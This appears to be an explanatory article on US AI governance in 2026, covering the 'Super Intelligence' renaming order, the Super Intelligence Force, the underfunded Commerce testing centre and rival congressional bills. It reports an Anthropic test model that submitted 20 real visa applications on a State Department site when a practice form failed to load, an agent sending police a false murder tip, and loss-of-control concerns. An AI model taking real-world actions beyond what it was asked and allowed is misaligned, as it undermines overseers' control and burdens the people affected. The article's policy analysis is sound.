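On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

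The order changed no statute, and the lawyer Jennifer Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay as they were for now. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence, using a definition from a 2020 act (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*) that is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new definition, but only Congress can put one into law.

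The White House said the new name better conveyed what the technology could do. Hindustan Times said the aim was to improve the public's view of AI at a time when many Americans blamed it for high electricity prices and lost jobs. On that reading, Trump was trying to change what Baumgartner and Jones call the policy image, which would not require changing the technology, the laws or the agencies.

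Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI beyond human ability, so Trump's rebranding of AI as "superintelligence" made an awkward subject harder to discuss. An official who warns a colleague about superintelligence now has to explain that she means AI beyond human ability, not the department's chatbot. Senator Sanders wants to ban artificial superintelligence, and the White House is running a competition for children to explore "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in early December that some agencies were still writing "AI", although Trump had called people who did not use his term "the enemy". That week Trump said the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

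### Four lawyers and a 120-day report

Trump signed the renaming order on the same day that he and six technology companies agreed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its first stated task is to make sure America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. It is also supposed to protect Americans' interests and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The Associated Press reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

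Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four trained as lawyers, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term. Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor helped build Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest American venture capital firms. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members.

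CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reported that the president considered staying ahead of China and keeping AI's economic gains more important than answering public concern. Clayton made the case on safety grounds, saying in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would expose the country to its adversaries. This worry is more reasonable for a weapon than for a system that its developer might not be able to control. Having a better weapon than a rival usually makes a country safer, but being first to build such a system would bring the danger sooner.

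The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects in the reported charter, which include banking, farming, the water supply, civil liberties and the harm that too much regulation might do. The charter also covers whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards.

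At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers. The study covers the usual subjects of cybersecurity and biosecurity, as well as "model control and accountability", which seems to include loss of control. The advisers include David Sacks, who had been suspicious of September's alarm about AI. The Force's members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg.

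The Force already had its first case. While testing a model, Anthropic had told it to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode itself. The Force's leaders responded by warning companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", though they had no law that let them punish it. They put Michael in charge of designing a system for companies to report such incidents. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training and testing.

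The Justice Department set up its own task force under a memorandum of 13 October, to act as its main contact with Clayton's. The memorandum, which the law firm Bracewell describes in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is about misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies committing fraud. Prosecutors need somebody to charge, so the memorandum doesn't help when a model does something nobody intended, such as filling in 20 visa forms because a web page failed to load.

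### The Commerce centre in 2026

In April the government appointed Collin Burns as director of the testing centre, then still called CAISI, and removed him within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has since also been the centre's acting director.

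NIST staff had reportedly objected to Paul Christiano in 2024 because of his ties to effective altruism, whereas the White House objected to Burns because of a former employer that the administration was in a dispute with. The government can't easily turn candidates away, because most people who can test an advanced model learned how at the few companies that build them.

The centre also stopped publishing its findings about the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Because the centre cannot give orders, it has little influence except through what it publishes. There can still be good reasons to keep a test secret, since a detailed account of how a model hacks a bank could help criminals do the same.

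In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They were to answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. By November two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

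Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Kratsios had told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### Three cents a head

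Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026, as in each of the previous two years. The Associated Press reports that this is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make that budget about $80 million. For a national security comparison, Senate appropriators proposed $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027, according to MeriTalk. The last column shows each budget per person, based on populations of roughly 340 million for the United States and 69 million for the United Kingdom.

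| Agency | Budget a year, $ million | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce testing centre, fiscal 2026 | 10 | 3 cents |
| UK AI Security Institute | about 80 | about $1.15 |
| CISA, Senate proposal for fiscal 2027 | 2,680 | about $7.90 |

CISA's job is far larger than testing AI, so changes in funding are more telling than total budgets. The senators proposed raising CISA's budget by about $77 million, nearly eight times the testing centre's entire budget. They wanted CISA to spend at least $5 million, half the centre's budget, on AI-assisted tests of the government's own defences.

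The British institute had more than 100 technical employees in 2025. If the American centre spent as much per technical employee, $10 million would pay for about a dozen. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" but doesn't say how many people work there.

The centre's budget stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, even as AI came to be seen as a security issue and advanced from writing passable essays to breaking into companies' computer systems. Over the same period, the centre had three names under two presidents and adopted a new list of priorities.

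### The agency each bill would choose

Members of Congress who wanted to act disagreed about who should do the work. The table compares four of their bills.

| Bill and sponsors | Agency | Main power | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | NSA, under rules written by the Commerce Department | Review models before release | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
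| H.R. 9363 (Obernolte) | The Commerce centre, made permanent | Test models and develop standards | National security and other risks of advanced AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Department of Homeland Security | Order a shutdown in an emergency | Emergencies, including loss of control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A new regulator | Write safety rules during a pause in development | AI beyond human ability |

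The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make Trump's voluntary scheme mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models and explain how they had trained and tested them. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the NSA could stop a dangerous model only if it had enough staff to finish on time. Gottheimer argued that private testing firms lacked the capacity and security clearances to do the reviews.

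Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to write the Commerce centre into law, which would make it harder for a president to close. The House science committee approved his bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorises up to $20 million a year until 2032, but other committees decide each year how much to provide. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would have exceeded the British budget. He withdrew the proposal because he could not yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the increase.

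Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting it in November to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

The two bills that directly address loss of control or superintelligence would give officials the power to stop some AI activities, while the bills that concentrate on testing would have them check whether models can help with weapons or hacking. The difference makes sense because a test can show that a model can provide instructions for making nerve gas, but a government that fears losing control of a model also needs a way to switch it off. Bills about loss of control would therefore require more of companies, which makes them harder to pass however seriously legislators take the danger.

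### Chairs who want to keep their subjects

Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California, both Democrats, wanted the House to create a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January 2027, had been open to the idea before the election and in October would not rule it out. In November, some Democrats who expected to chair existing committees were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report, citing Semafor.

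The existing committees had reason to protect their roles, because a select committee could take some of the attention from all of them. The House sent Gottheimer's bill to both the energy and commerce committee and the intelligence committee. Obernolte's bill falls under the science committee, which oversees NIST, and the homeland security committee had already held a demonstration of Anthropic's Mythos model.

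Chairs of existing committees may also have a public-spirited reason to object. Their staff already know the agencies they oversee, while a new panel might spend its first year getting set up. But the chairs' opposition isn't a sign that they think AI risk is science fiction. They would have little reason to lobby to keep a subject they considered ridiculous, and a chair who thinks AI will be the most important issue of the decade has the most to lose by giving it up.

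In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a similar proposal for a joint committee of both houses. He challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee. Congress previously had one for atomic energy. For now, the members most worried about AI have a House caucus, which can study incidents and suggest bills but has no formal authority over either.

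### Does the description decide the agency?

In 2026, four members of Congress all described the break-in at Hugging Face as a serious danger but turned to different parts of government to deal with it. This suggests that the way people describe a danger does not by itself decide which agency gets it. Obernolte called the break-in a "loss of control at OpenAI" and concluded that the Commerce centre's work was urgent. Josh Hawley responded with an investigation by his disaster subcommittee. Lieu cited the break-in in support of shutdown powers for the Department of Homeland Security, and Sanders cited it in support of a new regulator.

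Legislators' committee seats predict several of these choices better. Obernolte sits on the science committee and chose an agency it oversees, Gottheimer sits on the intelligence committee and chose the NSA, and Hawley chose his own subcommittee. They may know these agencies best, or want credit for what the agencies do. Lieu and Sanders fit the pattern less well, and the sample is small.

The June order better fits the idea that the perception of AI determines which agency deals with it. After that spring's demonstrations of Mythos, officials thought of AI as a hacking tool, and Trump gave the main decision to the NSA, the agency with the most expertise in hacking. But the NSA was also the obvious choice for testing AI's hacking ability quickly, because it already had the staff, the secrets and the money. It is therefore impossible to tell from the order whether perception mattered separately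 from the NSA's ability to do the job. The order also gave the Treasury a leading role, including a clearing house for software flaws, which few people would have predicted from the image of AI as a weapon.

The choice of Clayton is harder to explain. In September the public alarm was about companies losing control of their models. Trump had called that a hoax, and he appointed an intelligence chief without accepting that the danger was real. One possible reason is that the intelligence agencies had been asking for a greater role in evaluating models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Outlook India. Baumgartner and Jones would expect officials to ask for this when they see an issue being redefined in their favour, but officials also do so whenever a subject attracts money and attention.

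Clayton's career may have mattered as much as his title. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AI oversight to develop through discussion, as financial risk management had with the Federal Reserve and his old agency. The accord he now oversees resembles the rules for a company's accounts. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that reviews the whole arrangement. Clayton did not impose these terms, since Trump and the companies had agreed to them before Trump named him, but a former financial regulator was a natural fit to oversee them.

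Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees the choice of Clayton and Michael differently, telling the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs "executive discretion and secrecy". The classified tests and the unpublished scheme support his view. But the administration did not need an intelligence chief to withhold test results, because the Commerce centre had stopped publishing them by August, two months before Clayton's appointment, while it still belonged to a civilian department.

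Industry pressure seems to have affected how much power officials got more than which officials got it. It helps explain why 90 days became 30 and why companies police themselves under the accord. It does not explain the weakness of the Commerce centre, because OpenAI publicly asked for more money and support for the centre. OpenAI also lobbied Congress in September for mandatory national safety requirements, so not all industry pressure was against regulation.

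Party politics explains some personnel decisions, including the removal of Burns, but it is a poor explanation for the centre's small budget. Members of both parties voted to make the centre permanent, and its allocation was the same under Biden and Trump. The simplest explanation is that nobody with power over the budget made the centre's funding a priority. Obernolte came closest, but he withdrew his amendment.

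### What security officials look for

Intelligence and defence officials are good at some of this work. They can learn what Chinese laboratories are building, they know how foreign hackers operate, and they can handle details of biological weapons that a university should not publish. The Commerce centre has concentrated on similar dangers. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* describes the centre's tests of whether AI models can hack or help with weapons. Moving work from the centre to the NSA therefore changes what the work covers less than it might seem.

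Both agencies are better prepared for enemies than for accidents. The model that filed the visa applications had no hostile government behind it, stole nothing and used a public website. A test of its hacking skills might have found nothing alarming. People could notice the problem only by comparing what the model did with what Anthropic had asked it to do.

Testing for this is difficult even in simple cases. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI agents and is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether it had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake, so testers have to examine every step it took. There is still no standard way to do this, and the June order does not call for one.

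The administration is taking some steps to address the problem. Michael's reporting system could collect cases like the visa applications, and the science advisers are to study model control. On 3 December members of the Force met and agreed some deadlines with the companies that had signed the accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor and announce how it will ensure that its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January.

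The government has taken responsibility for testing how well models can hack, but has left companies to do most of the testing of whether their models follow instructions. The companies understand their models best, and an auditor may catch things that an official would miss. But each company chooses and pays its auditor, the accord has no legal force, and the administration has not said how it will check what the companies do.

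Consumers have a weaker claim on the Force's attention, although Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission exists to protect them. In one recent case, an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The case involved no foreign power and put no secrets at risk, but a detective could have spent a week investigating the wrong suspect. Ferguson could act if the company that made the agent had misled its customers, but the suspect, who was not a customer, would have to find a lawyer to seek redress.
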